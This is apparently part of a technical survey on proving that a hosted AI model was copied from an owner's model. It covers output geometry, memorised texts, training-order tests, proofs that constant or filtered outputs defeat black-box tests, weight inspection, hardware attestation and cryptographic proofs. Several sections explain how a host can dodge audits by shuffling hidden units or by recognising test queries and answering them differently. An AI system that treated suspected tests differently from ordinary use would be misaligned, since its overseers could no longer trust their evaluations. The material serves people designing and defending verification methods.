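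To check an output, the owner reverses the stretching and rotation and sees whether the resulting vector has length 1. This requires only one position in one reply. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on models from four families, after first moving each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces so that the subspace test could not tell them apart. The outputs were always closest to the ellipse of the model that had produced them, by several orders of magnitude, even when one of the alternatives was the second-to-last saved version of the same model.

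Such precision makes the ellipse a poor test of whether one model was derived from another, because a host that changes the last layer even slightly also changes the ellipse. For this reason, Finlayson and colleagues do not count it as a fingerprint. In principle, the ellipse should survive fine-tuning that doesn't change the final rescaling or the last layer, as with some LoRA fine-tuning, but their experiments don't cover this case.

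The ellipse, however, is very hard to forge. Someone who collects enough outputs through an API can work out a model's subspace and invent outputs that lie in it, but working out the ellipse takes roughly $h^2/2$ complete outputs. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting them for GPT-3.5 Turbo would have cost about $150,000 at September 2025 prices. For a model with 70 billion weights, they extrapolate that calculating the ellipse from the outputs would take thousands of years on 64 processors. A match is therefore strong evidence that the output came from someone who had the owner's last layer, although anyone could have that layer if the owner has published the weights.

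### Texts that a model remembers

If the API returns probabilities for text the owner supplies, the owner can check how well a model remembers a particular passage. EverTracer, a planted fingerprint from Xu and colleagues, uses this check. The owner fine-tunes the model on 100 ordinary news texts and trains a separate reference model on 1,000 other texts from the same source. The fingerprint has no unusual key or fixed response that the host could notice.

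To tell a remembered text from a merely predictable one, the owner makes several altered copies $x_1,\dots,x_m$ of each text $x$ by replacing 30 per cent of its tokens with similar ones, and calculates

$$V(x)=\log p(x)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log p(x_k).$$

A model that has memorised the text will assign it a much higher probability than the copies, which makes $V$ large. But $V$ can also be large because the replacements made the copies read badly. To correct for this, the owner subtracts the reference model's $V$ from the suspect model's. In one fine-tuned Llama 2 model, the test detected 79 per cent of the planted texts with this correction and 12 per cent without it.

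After Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their fingerprinted models on other data, the test recognised between 15 and 98 of the 100 planted texts and at most 5 per cent of unseen ones. Texts from XSum, a collection of news articles, lasted best. The test recognised at least 82 of them in 11 of 12 cases and 15 in the other.

Even 15 can be good evidence, because if the texts are independent, a model that has seen none of them would reach 15 only about once in 7,000 times. But an unrelated model could also reach 15 if its developer trained on the same texts. Both collections in the experiments are public, so an owner would do better to plant private texts.

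### The order of the training data

An owner who planted nothing can still test for memory of the original training data. Models tend to remember recent training examples better than earlier ones, and developers normally shuffle their data at random before training. The result of the owner's shuffle can't affect a model that has no connection with the owner's training run. So if a suspect model systematically finds later examples more likely, the two must be connected. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turn this idea into a test. (A palimpsest is a parchment that still shows traces of earlier writing.)

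The owner takes a random sample of $n$ training sequences, typically of 64 tokens each, and gets the suspect model's log-probability for each one. To correct for predictability, the owner subtracts an independent reference model's log-probability. The owner then ranks the sequences by the result and calculates the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between these ranks and the training order. If the suspect model is independent,

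$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

follows a known distribution (Student's t with $n-2$ degrees of freedom), which gives the p-value.

The correlations are small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many sequences. A correlation of 0.02 has a p-value of 0.26 over 1,000 sequences, which is not statistically significant, but a p-value of about one in eight billion over 100,000 sequences.

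Unlike LLMPrint's cutoff, this p-value doesn't depend on a sample of unrelated models. If the suspect model is independent, every order of the examples was equally likely, regardless of what the examples contain or how well the model predicts them. This matters most when independent developers use the same data. Kuditipudi and colleagues ran Model Provenance Testing on two models from the open Pythia family that were trained separately on nearly the same data. The two models agreed with each other more often than one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned descendant. Calibrated on ten unrelated models, the test gave a p-value of about 0.00001 for the two independent models, which would have supported a false accusation.

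Kuditipudi and colleagues ran the training-order test on 41 models derived from Pythia and OLMo, two families with public training data. According to their tables, the p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ for 34 of the models and higher for the other seven, though the abstract gives only six exceptions. Four of the seven had p-values of $1.5\times10^{-5}$ or less. The test gave little or no evidence of derivation for the other three, which all have about 1.4 billion weights.

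These three models had also become much worse at predicting general text. Their average loss was between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3 for the models they came from. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that a host can avoid detection only by badly degrading the model. But that degradation may not matter to a host that has adapted the model to a narrow task and doesn't need it to predict other kinds of text well.

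The order of the training data can remain detectable after much further training. For one OLMo model, the test still detected the order of the first pass through the data after training on another 544 billion tokens, with a p-value below $10^{-10}$. The test also revealed that a widely used Pythia model was mislabelled. The model was described as trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but it showed no trace of that version's order and matched the order of the original data with a p-value of about $10^{-60}$.

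A significant result shows that a model is connected to the training order, but not necessarily that its weights were copied. For example, four Pythia models of different sizes all match the same order because their developers trained each of them on it, although none was derived from another. An owner who keeps the order private can largely rule out the possibility that someone trained a separate model on it.

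The test also works best with a reference model that most owners won't have and may have to train. For one Pythia model, using 20 million tokens, the p-value was $8\times10^{-20}$ when the reference was a model of the same size trained on nearly the same data in a different order. It was 0.008 with Llama 3 as the reference and 0.21 without a reference.

### Estimating the probabilities from text

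Kuditipudi and colleagues also ran the test without access to probabilities. They gave OLMo-7B the first 16 tokens of each of three million training sequences and recorded whether its next token matched the real one. A single reply gives only a yes or no, a very rough estimate of a probability, but the test needs only a ranking, and errors average out over millions of sequences. The p-value was $1.6\times10^{-4}$ with one reply per sequence, $5.6\times10^{-7}$ with four and $6.4\times10^{-6}$ with sixteen.

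The training-order test works without output probabilities, but they make it much stronger for the same effort. When the researchers could score whole sequences, they got a p-value of about $10^{-27}$ from one million of them for a fine-tuned version of the same model. With or without probabilities, the test needs the model to continue the training text instead of replying to it, so an owner would probably also need control over the input format.

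The test can also work on text that the owner only observes, such as posts from a social media account. One version counts how often short runs of tokens in the text also appear in each batch of the owner's training data, then checks whether later batches have more matches. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens of text and 0.002 with 6.4 million, which is more than a single account is likely to write.

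Another version needs far less text but much more computing power. The owner repeats the last part of training several times with the data in a different order each time, then checks whether the observed text is more likely under the original model than under the retrained ones. With three versions of OLMo 2 7B trained on the last 50 billion tokens in different orders, 640 tokens of text gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials had p-values above 0.06. In experiments with very small models, the test stopped working once the host had fine-tuned the model on about 1 per cent as much data as in the original training.

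### Which tests need probabilities?

For LLMPrint and the training-order test, probabilities mainly reduce the number of queries. The geometric tests, however, need accurate probabilities for thousands of tokens at one position, most of them extremely rare. If a token has probability $p$, an estimate from $n$ replies has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{np}$. For a single token with a probability of one in a million, an estimate to within 10 per cent would take about 100 million replies.

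EverTracer uses output probabilities, and Xu and colleagues describe a version that works without them as an open challenge. An owner could try to estimate the probabilities from repeated replies, as in the training-order test, but that test averages the errors over millions of sequences, and EverTracer has only 100 planted texts to average over.

Reducing the number of queries can still determine whether an owner can run a test at all. If a service allowed 10,000 queries a day, LLMPrint would take a few minutes with probabilities and three days with text. The training-order test would take ten days if the service scored whole sequences and the owner needed 100,000 of them, as in the Pythia experiments. The text-only test on OLMo would take 300 days, even with one reply per sequence. Kuditipudi and colleagues also estimated that running the test through a commercial API that predicts one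 token at a time would cost only about $180 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. But it would need 56 million requests, which would take more than 15 years at the same daily limit.

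## What can be verified if the model returns the same output to every query?

Extra queries and extra access help an owner only if the service's answers depend on the model's weights, and the host decides whether they do. If the host answers every request with "Service unavailable", the owner can't use any API-based test to tell whether the service's model is derived from theirs or independent.

### The proof

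A test has a rule for choosing queries, which may depend on earlier answers, and a rule for reaching a verdict. Let $R$ be any random choices the owner makes, such as which keys to send, and let $c$ be the host's fixed answer.

The first query, $q_1$, depends only on $R$, because the owner hasn't seen any answers yet. The answer is $c$, whichever model the host has. The second query can depend on $R$, $q_1$ and the first answer, but all of these are the same for a derived model and an independent one, so $q_2$ is the same too. Repeating this step for $m$ queries gives the record

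$$T=(q_1,c,q_2,c,\dots,q_m,c),$$

which depends only on $R$. The owner bases the verdict on $T$ and $R$, so the weights can't affect the verdict either:

$$\Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{derived})=\Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{independent}).$$

The left side is the true positive rate and the right side is the false positive rate. A test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of independent models therefore catches 1 per cent of derived ones. The owner could catch every derived model by flagging every service, but would also accuse every innocent host. An owner who thought there was a 30 per cent chance of a copy before the test should still think so after it, whatever the verdict.

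This can also hold when the answers vary. A host could return random proverbs or forward every query to an unrelated model. The record would vary from one run to the next, but its distribution would be the same whatever the suspect model's weights.

The proof covers adaptive queries, because it lets each query depend on everything before it. Input-format control doesn't help, because it only fixes the tokens that the host passes to the model, and this host ignores the model's reply. Output probabilities don't help either, because the host's software can report −1.2 for every token, including tokens in text that the owner supplied for scoring. The ellipse that Finlayson and colleagues describe is very hard to forge, but a host that wants to hide a copy has no reason to forge the owner's ellipse.

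The output here includes everything the owner can observe, even how long the reply takes to arrive. If a host runs the model and then discards its reply, the delay might still reveal something about the model, but the host can prevent this by not running the model.

### When the answers depend only slightly on the weights

Real services usually fall between a fixed answer and an unaltered one, so it helps to know how much a test can achieve when the weights have a small effect. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of the record for a derived model and $P_0$ the distribution for an independent one. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set $A$ of records:

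$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)=\max_A|P_1(A)-P_0(A)|=\frac12\sum_t|P_1(t)-P_0(t)|.$$

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same record. For example, if a derived model answers a question "yes" 60 per cent of the time, an independent model does so 50 per cent of the time, and both otherwise answer "no", the distance is 0.1.

A test flags some set of records. (If the verdict involves random choices by the owner, the record can include them.) The true positive rate is the probability of that set under $P_1$, and the false positive rate is its probability under $P_0$, so the gap between the rates can't exceed the total variation distance (TV). Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses the same distance to find the lowest possible error rate, which is $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$ if the two cases are equally likely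 in advance.

The owner can calculate a limit for many queries from a limit for one. Suppose that, for any query and any record so far, a derived and an independent model have distributions for the next answer that are at most $\tau$ apart. We can run the two models side by side and link their random draws so that they agree as often as possible. If the two distributions are at distance $\tau$, the linked draws differ with probability exactly $\tau$.

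Both models receive the same first query, and their answers agree with probability at least $1-\tau$. If they agree, the owner sends both models the same second query, and the second answers again agree with probability at least $1-\tau$. After $m$ queries, the two records are identical with probability at least $(1-\tau)^m$. A test can only give different verdicts if the records differ, so

$$\text{true positive rate}-\text{false positive rate}\le 1-(1-\tau)^m.$$

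Srivastava proves this bound for independent draws. Linking the answers one at a time extends it to queries that depend on earlier answers.

With $\tau=0.001$ and 300 queries, the gap is at most $1-0.999^{300}\approx 0.26$. A test with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would then catch at most 27 per cent of derived models. Reaching a gap of 0.9 would take at least 2,300 queries.

How close a test can get to the bound depends on how the two models' outputs differ. If a derived model includes a secret phrase in one reply out of a thousand and an independent model never does, the owner can flag any service that produces the phrase. With 300 queries, this catches 26 per cent of derived models and makes no false accusations, so it reaches the bound exactly. If instead the derived model says "yes" 50.1 per cent of the time and the independent model 50 per cent, $\tau$ is the same, but the best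 test with 300 queries has a gap of only about 1.4 percentage points.

### How scoring rules treat a constant answer

The proof shows that the two error rates are equal for a constant service. The scoring rule determines their shared value, which can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The table applies several scoring rules to a service that always returns the letter "A" and to one that always returns "Service unavailable".

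| Test | Always "A" | Always "Service unavailable" |
|---|---|---|
| Ten planted keys, none with either text as its response | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 20 multiple-choice items, with each letter the target five times | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Stemma, 40 questions in four orders | 40 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| LLMPrint, if a tie counts as a preference for the first word | nearly all of 300 | nearly all of 300 |
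| LLMPrint, if a tie counts as a mismatch | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

The usual test for a planted key, used in *Construction-Driven Injection*, is whether the reply begins with the planted response. A fixed output normally matches no keys. But the ten keys in Instructional Fingerprinting share one response, the Japanese word for hedgehog, so a service that returned that word to every query would match all ten. If each key had a different response, a fixed output could match only one.

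The sentence-structure test by Sun and colleagues checks whether each reply fits a template. If all 100 replies are identical, a consistent judge would count either 100 matches or none.

Because Wu and colleagues vary the target letters in their multiple-choice test, a service that always returns the same letter scores roughly at chance. The independent models in their experiments averaged between 10 and 31 per cent, so such a service looks much like one of them. However, with the cutoff of five hits that suited Mistral, the test would still flag a service that always returned "A" if five of the 20 targets were "A". Because Stemma rotates the options, a fixed letter always matches exactly a quarter of its 160 recorded choices.

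Repetition can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a host returns the same 20-token text to 1,000 questions, and eight of the 20 tokens happen to be on the green list of Gloaguen and colleagues' watermark. Counting all 20,000 tokens would put the green share 49 standard deviations above the expected 25 per cent. The watermark test avoids this by counting each distinct pair of tokens only once, which leaves about 20 tokens and an excess of 1.5 standard deviations, below the cutoff of 3.09.

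### Ties in LLMPrint and the training-order test

If a service never returns either word of an LLMPrint pair, the counts are tied at zero. According to the formula that Hu and colleagues give for text-only access, the suspect model's bit is

$$\hat b_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c_j^+\ge c_j^-,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $c_j^+$ and $c_j^-$ are the counts for the first and second word. A tie therefore counts as a preference for the first word. The formula for output probabilities has the same effect, because it gives a probability of zero to any word missing from the top-k list and then compares the two values with the same "greater than or equal" sign.

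This rule would favour a match because the search looks for prompts that make the owner's model rank the first word above the second, so most of the owner's bits should be 1. A constant service would have a 1 for every tied pair and would agree with the owner's model on nearly all of them. In the experiments, unrelated models agreed on an average of 14 per cent of bits, with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points. If the 13 models used for calibration behaved similarly, the cutoff would be about 27 per cent, and the test would flag any service that always returned "Service unavailable".

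The software may not follow the formula. The algorithm in the paper's appendix sets a bit to 1 if the model prefers the first word, but the algorithm has no separate rule for ties. The results also fit poorly with a rule that counts ties as matches, because unrelated models should often return neither word in 100 attempts. Those ties would raise their agreement well above 14 per cent if most of the owner's bits were 1. An owner should decide how to handle ties before running the test. The safest choice is to leave out tied prompts and report no result if too few remain.

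The training-order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues also needs a rule for ties. If a host reports the same log-probability for every token, all sequences of 64 tokens get the same score, and the usual formula for rank correlation divides zero by zero. The general version of the test compares the real training order with many random orders and breaks ties at random, which makes every possible p-value equally likely. An owner who counted each tie in their own favour would get the lowest possible p-value against every service that returns constant output.

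Subtracting a reference model's log-probabilities removes the ties, but the ranking then comes entirely from the reference model. If that model is independent of the training order, the p-value is again random.

Some tests cannot return "no match". In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, LLMmap always returned the nearest of five known models, so it would have returned one even for a fixed error message. TOPF, the method of Yang and colleagues, also scores every reply, even a fixed one. An owner can find such problems before a dispute by running the test on a small program that returns the same string to every request.

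### Guarantees for useful services

The usual reply to the impossibility proof is that nobody would pay for a service that always gives the same answer. Researchers therefore limit their guarantees to hosts that keep the model useful. *Construction-Driven Injection* assumes that the host may block abnormal inputs but makes only changes that preserve the model's usefulness. Wu and colleagues assume that the service answers ordinary prompts, including the owner's.

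Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, give a formal version of this condition for classifiers, models that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. They define *unremovability* through a game. The owner trains a model $M$, generates a secret marking key $mk$ and a verification key $vk$, and plants a mark to obtain $\hat M$. An attacker then receives $\hat M$ and $vk$, knows how the marking method works and produces a new model $\tilde M$. If $f(x)$ is the correct label for input $x$, the attacker wins if

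$$\Pr_x[\tilde M(x)=f(x)]\approx\Pr_x[M(x)=f(x)]\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Verify}(mk,vk,\tilde M)=0.$$

An attacker wins by producing a new model that is about as accurate as the original but fails the check. A mark is unremovable if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning.

The host can't win this game with a constant classifier if the original model is accurate. With ten equally common labels, a constant classifier is right 10 per cent of the time, while the original might be right 93 per cent. The check would still fail to detect that the host had copied the model, but this isn't a successful removal under the definition. Adi and colleagues set such models aside because they are "of no use in practice".

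They also limit the attacker's running time, because an attacker with enough time could train an accurate model from scratch, and that model wouldn't contain the mark either. If an attacker can remove the mark within the limit while keeping the model accurate, the same procedure must also turn any other model into an equally accurate one in the same time, so stealing the marked model would have saved the attacker no work.

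### What the usefulness condition leaves open

The definition doesn't specify how close the two accuracies must be. *CREDIT* (2026), a method for detecting models trained to imitate an owner's model, sets explicit limits. It lets an attacker lower accuracy by up to 0, 3, 5 or 10 per cent while trying to remove the statistical connection to the owner's model. The test had an AUC of 1 at every limit. But under the 3 per cent limit, the attack lowered accuracy only from 73.2 to 73.0 per cent, far less than allowed. The experiment doesn't cover a host willing to accept a larger loss.

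Accuracy also depends on which inputs count, so the degraded models that the training-order test did not detect might still suit a narrow task. A service can also be highly accurate and reveal almost nothing about its weights. For example, a service might convert dates from one format to another and return a fixed error message for any other input. If a derived model and an independent model both convert each valid date correctly at least 99.9 per cent of the time, the distributions of their answers to any query are at most 0.001 apart, because both give at least 99.9 per cent probability to the same answer. By the earlier bound, 300 queries then give a gap of at most 0.26. In general, the more completely a task determines the right answer, the less an owner can learn from a model that performs it well.

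Large language models used for open conversation are different because they can answer a query well in many ways, so an owner can look for a model's habits in its answers. A host that keeps such a model useful can't defeat a test simply by returning the same output to every query, but the test may still fail for other reasons.

The game also doesn't account for changes over time, because the attacker hands over one model and both conditions apply to it. A real host can run a useful service for 51 weeks of the year and return a fixed error message during the week of an investigation. No test run in that week could tell a copy from an independent model. A host that recognises the owner's queries can change its answers to those queries alone, as *The Fingerprinting Paradox* describes for a related problem.

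An owner can reduce this risk by testing before making an accusation. Answers collected while the service was working remain valid evidence after the host switches it off, though the host may deny having sent them. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signed record for each API call that would make such a denial harder. The service computes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the request and another of the complete answer, then signs the pair. Changing the request or the answer afterwards would invalidate the signature. For answers that arrive in pieces, a chain of hashes also reveals missing or reordered pieces.

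The signature provides no information about the model. Guan explicitly excludes proof of which weights the service used, and notes that if the signer is dishonest, the record proves only that the signer signed it. The signature can still be useful to an owner if the signer is the host, because the host would find it hard to deny giving the answers.

Shutting down may itself be evidence. The proof compares two services that behave in the same way and differ only in their weights, but hosts with something to hide may be more likely to shut down. Suppose that half of all hosts with a copied model would do so when accused, compared with one in ten innocent hosts. If the owner had put the chance of a copy at 30 per cent, a shutdown would raise it to

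$$\frac{0.3\times0.5}{0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.1}\approx 0.68.$$

But the owner has no good way to estimate these rates. An innocent host might also withdraw a service on a lawyer's advice or because it can't afford a dispute.

### Inspecting the weights

To get around the proof, an owner needs evidence that depends on the weights and that the host can't replace. The most direct option is to compare the two models' weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models started from separate random weights. A model distilled from another model's answers counts as independent under this definition, so the test suits an owner who wants to prove that the host copied the weights.

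The test relies on the order of the hidden units inside a layer being arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with all the weights that lead into and out of them, leaves the model's output unchanged. Because training starts from random weights and normally treats all units alike, every order was equally likely. The owner can therefore shuffle the units of their own model to create versions that were as likely as the original. A fine-tuned copy keeps the original order, so it resembles the original more closely than it resembles the shuffled versions. An independently trained model is no more likely to resemble the original than any shuffled version.

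With 99 shuffled versions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. To get much smaller values, Zhu and colleagues pair each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and measure how well the pairs follow the original order. They then combine the results from all layers. They tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design as Llama 7B, and the p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 through further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 had received. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2 70B.

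The p-value is exact if the owner trained their own model in the usual way, no matter how the other developer trained the suspect model. The owner can therefore avoid a false accusation without having to trust that developer. But a host can easily make this version of the test miss a copy by shuffling the hidden units before handing over the weights, which leaves the model's answers exactly the same.

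A second version of the test can withstand shuffling. Many language models have layers with two weight matrices whose rows correspond to the same hidden units. A host that shuffles the rows of one matrix has to shuffle the other in the same way, or the model's output will change. Zhu and colleagues match the units of the two models using one matrix, match them again using the other, and check whether the two matchings agree. The matchings agree for related models, even after shuffling. The test's result was close to zero for every related pair tested and spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 for 141 independent pairs, as a p-value should be. It also stayed very small when the researchers retrained individual layers of a derived model from scratch. The researchers have not proved this version's error rate, and they can't list every change a host might make.

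The tests also avoided falsely linking independently trained models, which is a problem for comparisons of behaviour. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design and data but different random starting weights and data order. They applied four weight-based tests at four points during training, and the lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable among so many.

Weight inspection requires the host to hand over a file, and someone has to check that the service uses it. A host could give the inspector an independent model and keep running a copy of the owner's model. If the owner has records of ordinary answers from the service, the inspector can run the same queries on the model in the file and check whether it would be likely to produce those answers. This check doesn't work if the only records are identical error messages. Each side may also object to letting the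 other see its weights, so they would probably need an inspector they both trust.

### Hardware attestation

A service can't establish which model it runs by labelling its answers. OpenAI's older API returns a field called "system_fingerprint", which is supposed to identify the configuration that handled a request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these labels for six model names over two months, always with the same prompt and settings. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different labels, and OpenAI doesn't document exactly what they mean. Even if a label never changed, the host would still choose its text, so the impossibility proof would still apply.

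*Hardware attestation* uses a signature backed by a processor instead of relying on the host's word. The host runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine. At startup, the environment records a commitment to the weights and settings, such as a hash. It then signs every answer with a key, and a hardware report links that key to the recorded configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis explain that an outsider can check, without seeing the weights, that a particular configuration produced an answer.

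Remote attestation can work even if every answer is the same, because the attestation report changes when the weights change. The report also covers the software around the model, so it would change if someone added a filter that replaces every reply with an error message. To recognise such a filter, the verifier needs to know which program the recorded hash belongs to.

Attestation identifies the file a service is running but doesn't show where that file came from. If the host changes a single weight, the file's hash no longer matches that of the owner's model, even though the changed model is plainly derived from the owner's. An owner therefore needs weight inspection as well as attestation. An inspector can examine a file and record its hash, and attestation can then confirm that the service runs that same file, which prevents the host from showing the inspector one model and serving another.

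The verifier has to trust the hardware maker and whoever set up the environment. Ristea and Mavroudis assume that the provider sets up the environment honestly and can't later alter the signed answers without detection. The method doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that commercial use would require suitable hardware, considerable engineering and a key-management system that doesn't yet exist for AI services.

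### Cryptographic proof of inference

A cryptographic proof can provide a similar link without relying on special hardware. The host first publishes a commitment to its weights, which Adi and colleagues compare to a locked vault because others can't see what is inside and the sender can't change it later. For each answer, the host then produces a proof that the committed weights give that answer to the owner's query. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the owner can check this without learning anything else about the weights.

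A host that ignores its model and returns a fixed error message can't produce a valid proof that the message came from the model, so it has to send the message without one, and the owner can see that the proof is missing. If the model chooses words at random, the proof also has to cover the random draw. Otherwise, the host could pick whichever possible answer it preferred.

To rely on a cryptographic proof, the owner has to trust the cryptography and the software that checks the proof, but not the host or a processor maker. Ristea and Mavroudis describe these methods as a subject of active research. Like attestation, the proof shows which weights the host used but not where they came from.

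In principle, a host could also prove something about the origin of the committed weights. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a fingerprint that an inspector calculates from a model's internal response to requests it should refuse. The paper suggests that outsiders could check the fingerprint through a hash, a zero-knowledge proof or a trusted third party, but describes all three as theoretical. The host would also have to prove that it calculated the fingerprint from the same weights that produce the service's answers.

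### Why the host has to take part

Only the host can provide the weights, run the model in a trusted environment or generate proofs about weights that nobody else has. An owner can't get any of these by sending more queries and needs either the host's consent or someone with the power to compel the host, such as a court.

An independent host may have good reason to agree, since an inspection could clear it. But it may also refuse because inspection would expose valuable weights or because attestation would require it to rebuild its service. A refusal, like a shutdown, is therefore weak evidence of copying. A developer that licenses its weights can reduce this uncertainty by requiring inspection or attestation in the contract, but the contract won't bind someone who stole the weights.

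## Can a test survive a host that treats suspected test queries differently?

A host that doesn't want to shut down can answer customers with the copied model and respond to any query that looks like a test with something else, such as a refusal or the output of an unrelated model.

Suppose an owner sends 20 queries, as many as Wu and colleagues use in their multiple-choice test, and a derived model gives the recorded answer 80 per cent of the time. The owner expects 16 hits. If the host recognises 90 per cent of the test queries and deflects them to answers that never match, only two reach the copied model on average, and the owner expects 1.6 hits. With $n$ queries, a hit rate of $h$ and a recognised share of $d$,

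$$\text{expected hits}=n(1-d)h.$$

If independent models match each query 10 per cent of the time, they average two hits, so the copy now scores lower than a typical independent model. A cutoff of eight hits would catch practically every derived model without the filter, but with the filter it flags only about one in 11,000, compared with one independent model in 2,400.

Sending 200 queries would bring the expected hits back to 16, but independent models would then average 20 accidental matches. Extra queries help only when accidental matches are rarer than the hits that get past the filter, as with planted keys that independent models almost never match.

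A host can deflect suspected test queries with almost no noticeable effect on ordinary users. If a service receives a million queries a day and 20 of them are tests, deflecting those 20 doesn't change the quality of the answers its customers get. The host therefore still fully meets the usefulness condition, so the condition doesn't protect the owner.

Wu and colleagues let the owner draw a new set of queries from a larger pool for each test. This helps against a host that remembers individual queries, but not against one that recognises the style the queries share.

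### Why sensitive queries stand out

*The Fingerprinting Paradox* proves that a host can always recognise certain kinds of test query to some extent. The paper covers image classifiers, and its tests check whether a model is unmodified, not who owns it. An owner gives a classifier to a host, which returns only a label for each image. The owner looks for images whose labels are likely to change if anyone alters the model, then compares the host's labels with the original ones. A dishonest host can keep the original model to answer suspected tests and use an altered one for all other queries.

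Let $g(x)$ be the label that the original model gives to image $x$, and let $g'(x)$ be the label from a randomly modified version of the model. The *sensitivity* of an image is the probability that the two labels differ:

$$s(x)=\Pr[g'(x)\neq g(x)].$$

The *sensitivity gap* is the average sensitivity of the owner's test images minus that of ordinary images:

$$\Delta=\bar s_{\text{test}}-\bar s_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

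The theorem states that, however the modifications are distributed,

$$\mathrm{TV}\ge|\Delta|,\qquad \mathrm{BA}_{\text{opt}}\ge\frac{1+|\Delta|}{2}.$$

TV is again the total variation distance, now between test queries and ordinary queries. BA is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of test queries a filter recognises and the share of ordinary queries it leaves alone. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and $\mathrm{BA}_{\text{opt}}$ is the highest balanced accuracy any filter can achieve.

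For any quantity between 0 and 1, the averages under two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance. Sensitivity is such a quantity, which gives the first inequality. The best possible filter has a balanced accuracy of $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, which gives the second inequality.

For example, suppose that modifications change the labels of test images 40 per cent of the time and those of ordinary images 7 per cent of the time. A host that knows none of the owner's secret images could modify its own copy of the model at random and treat every image whose label changes as a test. This would catch 40 per cent of the tests and leave 93 per cent of ordinary images alone, for a balanced accuracy of 66.5 per cent, which is exactly the guaranteed level.

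### Five frameworks for checking image classifiers

The paper applies the theorem to five published frameworks. IBSF searches for images for which the model gives several labels about equal probability, and SDBF searches for similar images where the boundaries between labels are steep. SSF searches for images whose outputs are very sensitive to small changes in the last layer. PublicCheck alters an image with a generative model until its label switches. MiSentry searches for images on which the original model and a collection of modified models disagree, while keeping the original's uncertainty within the range for ordinary images.

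The researchers used three classifier designs and three image collections, and made 30 modified models for each of the nine combinations. They then trained filters to recognise test images using the classifier's outputs and internal activations, and in some cases the image itself.

| Framework | Sensitivity gap | Guaranteed balanced accuracy | Tests recognised by a filter trained on this framework | Tests recognised by a filter trained on the other four | Queries needed after filtering |
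|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBSF | 0.387 | 69.3% | 99.9% | 100% | 96,400 |
| SDBF | 0.423 | 71.1% | 100% | 100% | at least 708,000 |
| SSF | 0.059 | 52.9% | 99.8% | 98.0% | 151,400 |
| PublicCheck | 0.223 | 61.1% | 98.1% | 54.4% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 0.137 | 56.9% | 96.1% | 65.7% | 2,589 |

The last column gives the number of queries needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least ten changed labels when the host knows the framework. A test using ordinary images would need only 221. Without a filter, IBSF would need about 30, fewer than ordinary images, but with filtering it would need far more than they do.

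Sensitivity accounts for only part of this. SSF has the smallest gap, but the filter trained on it recognised nearly all its images, probably because the search leaves other traces in them. The theorem therefore sets a minimum for how recognisable the queries are, and real filters can recognise far more of them than that minimum.

The filters also removed the most useful queries first. For PublicCheck, the formula $(1-d)h$ predicts that 0.55 per cent of queries would get past the filter and reveal a modification, but the measured figure was 0.38 per cent. The estimate of 1.6 hits in the opening example may also be too high.

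Keeping the choice of framework secret can help. A filter trained only on MiSentry recognised 25 per cent of PublicCheck's images, and 66 queries were then enough. Disguising the test images worked less well. The researchers designed a sixth framework, MAZE, to make test images resemble ordinary ones, and a filter trained on it recognised 60 per cent of its queries. But MAZE failed to alter about a quarter of its images, and the altered ones changed labels only 7.2 per cent of the time, against 7.1 per cent for ordinary images. MAZE needed 216 queries, five fewer than ordinary images.

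### What carries over to ownership tests

The measured recognition rates don't apply to ownership tests, which need almost the opposite kind of query: one whose answer stays the same when the host fine-tunes or quantizes the model. The theorem uses the absolute value of the gap, so unusually stable queries stand out too, but usually by less. If answers to ordinary queries change only 7 per cent of the time, perfectly stable queries create a gap of 0.07.

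The proof carries over because it works for any quantity between 0 and 1. If an owner selects queries on which independent models disagree with the owner's model unusually often, the selected queries differ from ordinary ones in disagreement instead of sensitivity. In the Stemma example, an unrelated model disagreed with the owner's on 19 of 40 random exam questions and 30 of 40 selected ones. The gap is 0.275, so some filter could tell these two sets apart with a balanced accuracy of at least 64 per cent. The example covers only one pair of models and uses random exam questions as a stand-in for customers' queries, but the conflict is general. The better a single query separates the owner's model from others, the more it differs from ordinary queries.

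Owners of language models can avoid this conflict by collecting weak evidence from many ordinary questions. If test queries come from the same distribution as customers' queries, any filter that examines queries one at a time deflects the same share of both. The host would have to deflect 90 per cent of its customers' questions to remove 90 per cent of the hits, so the usefulness condition again protects the owner.

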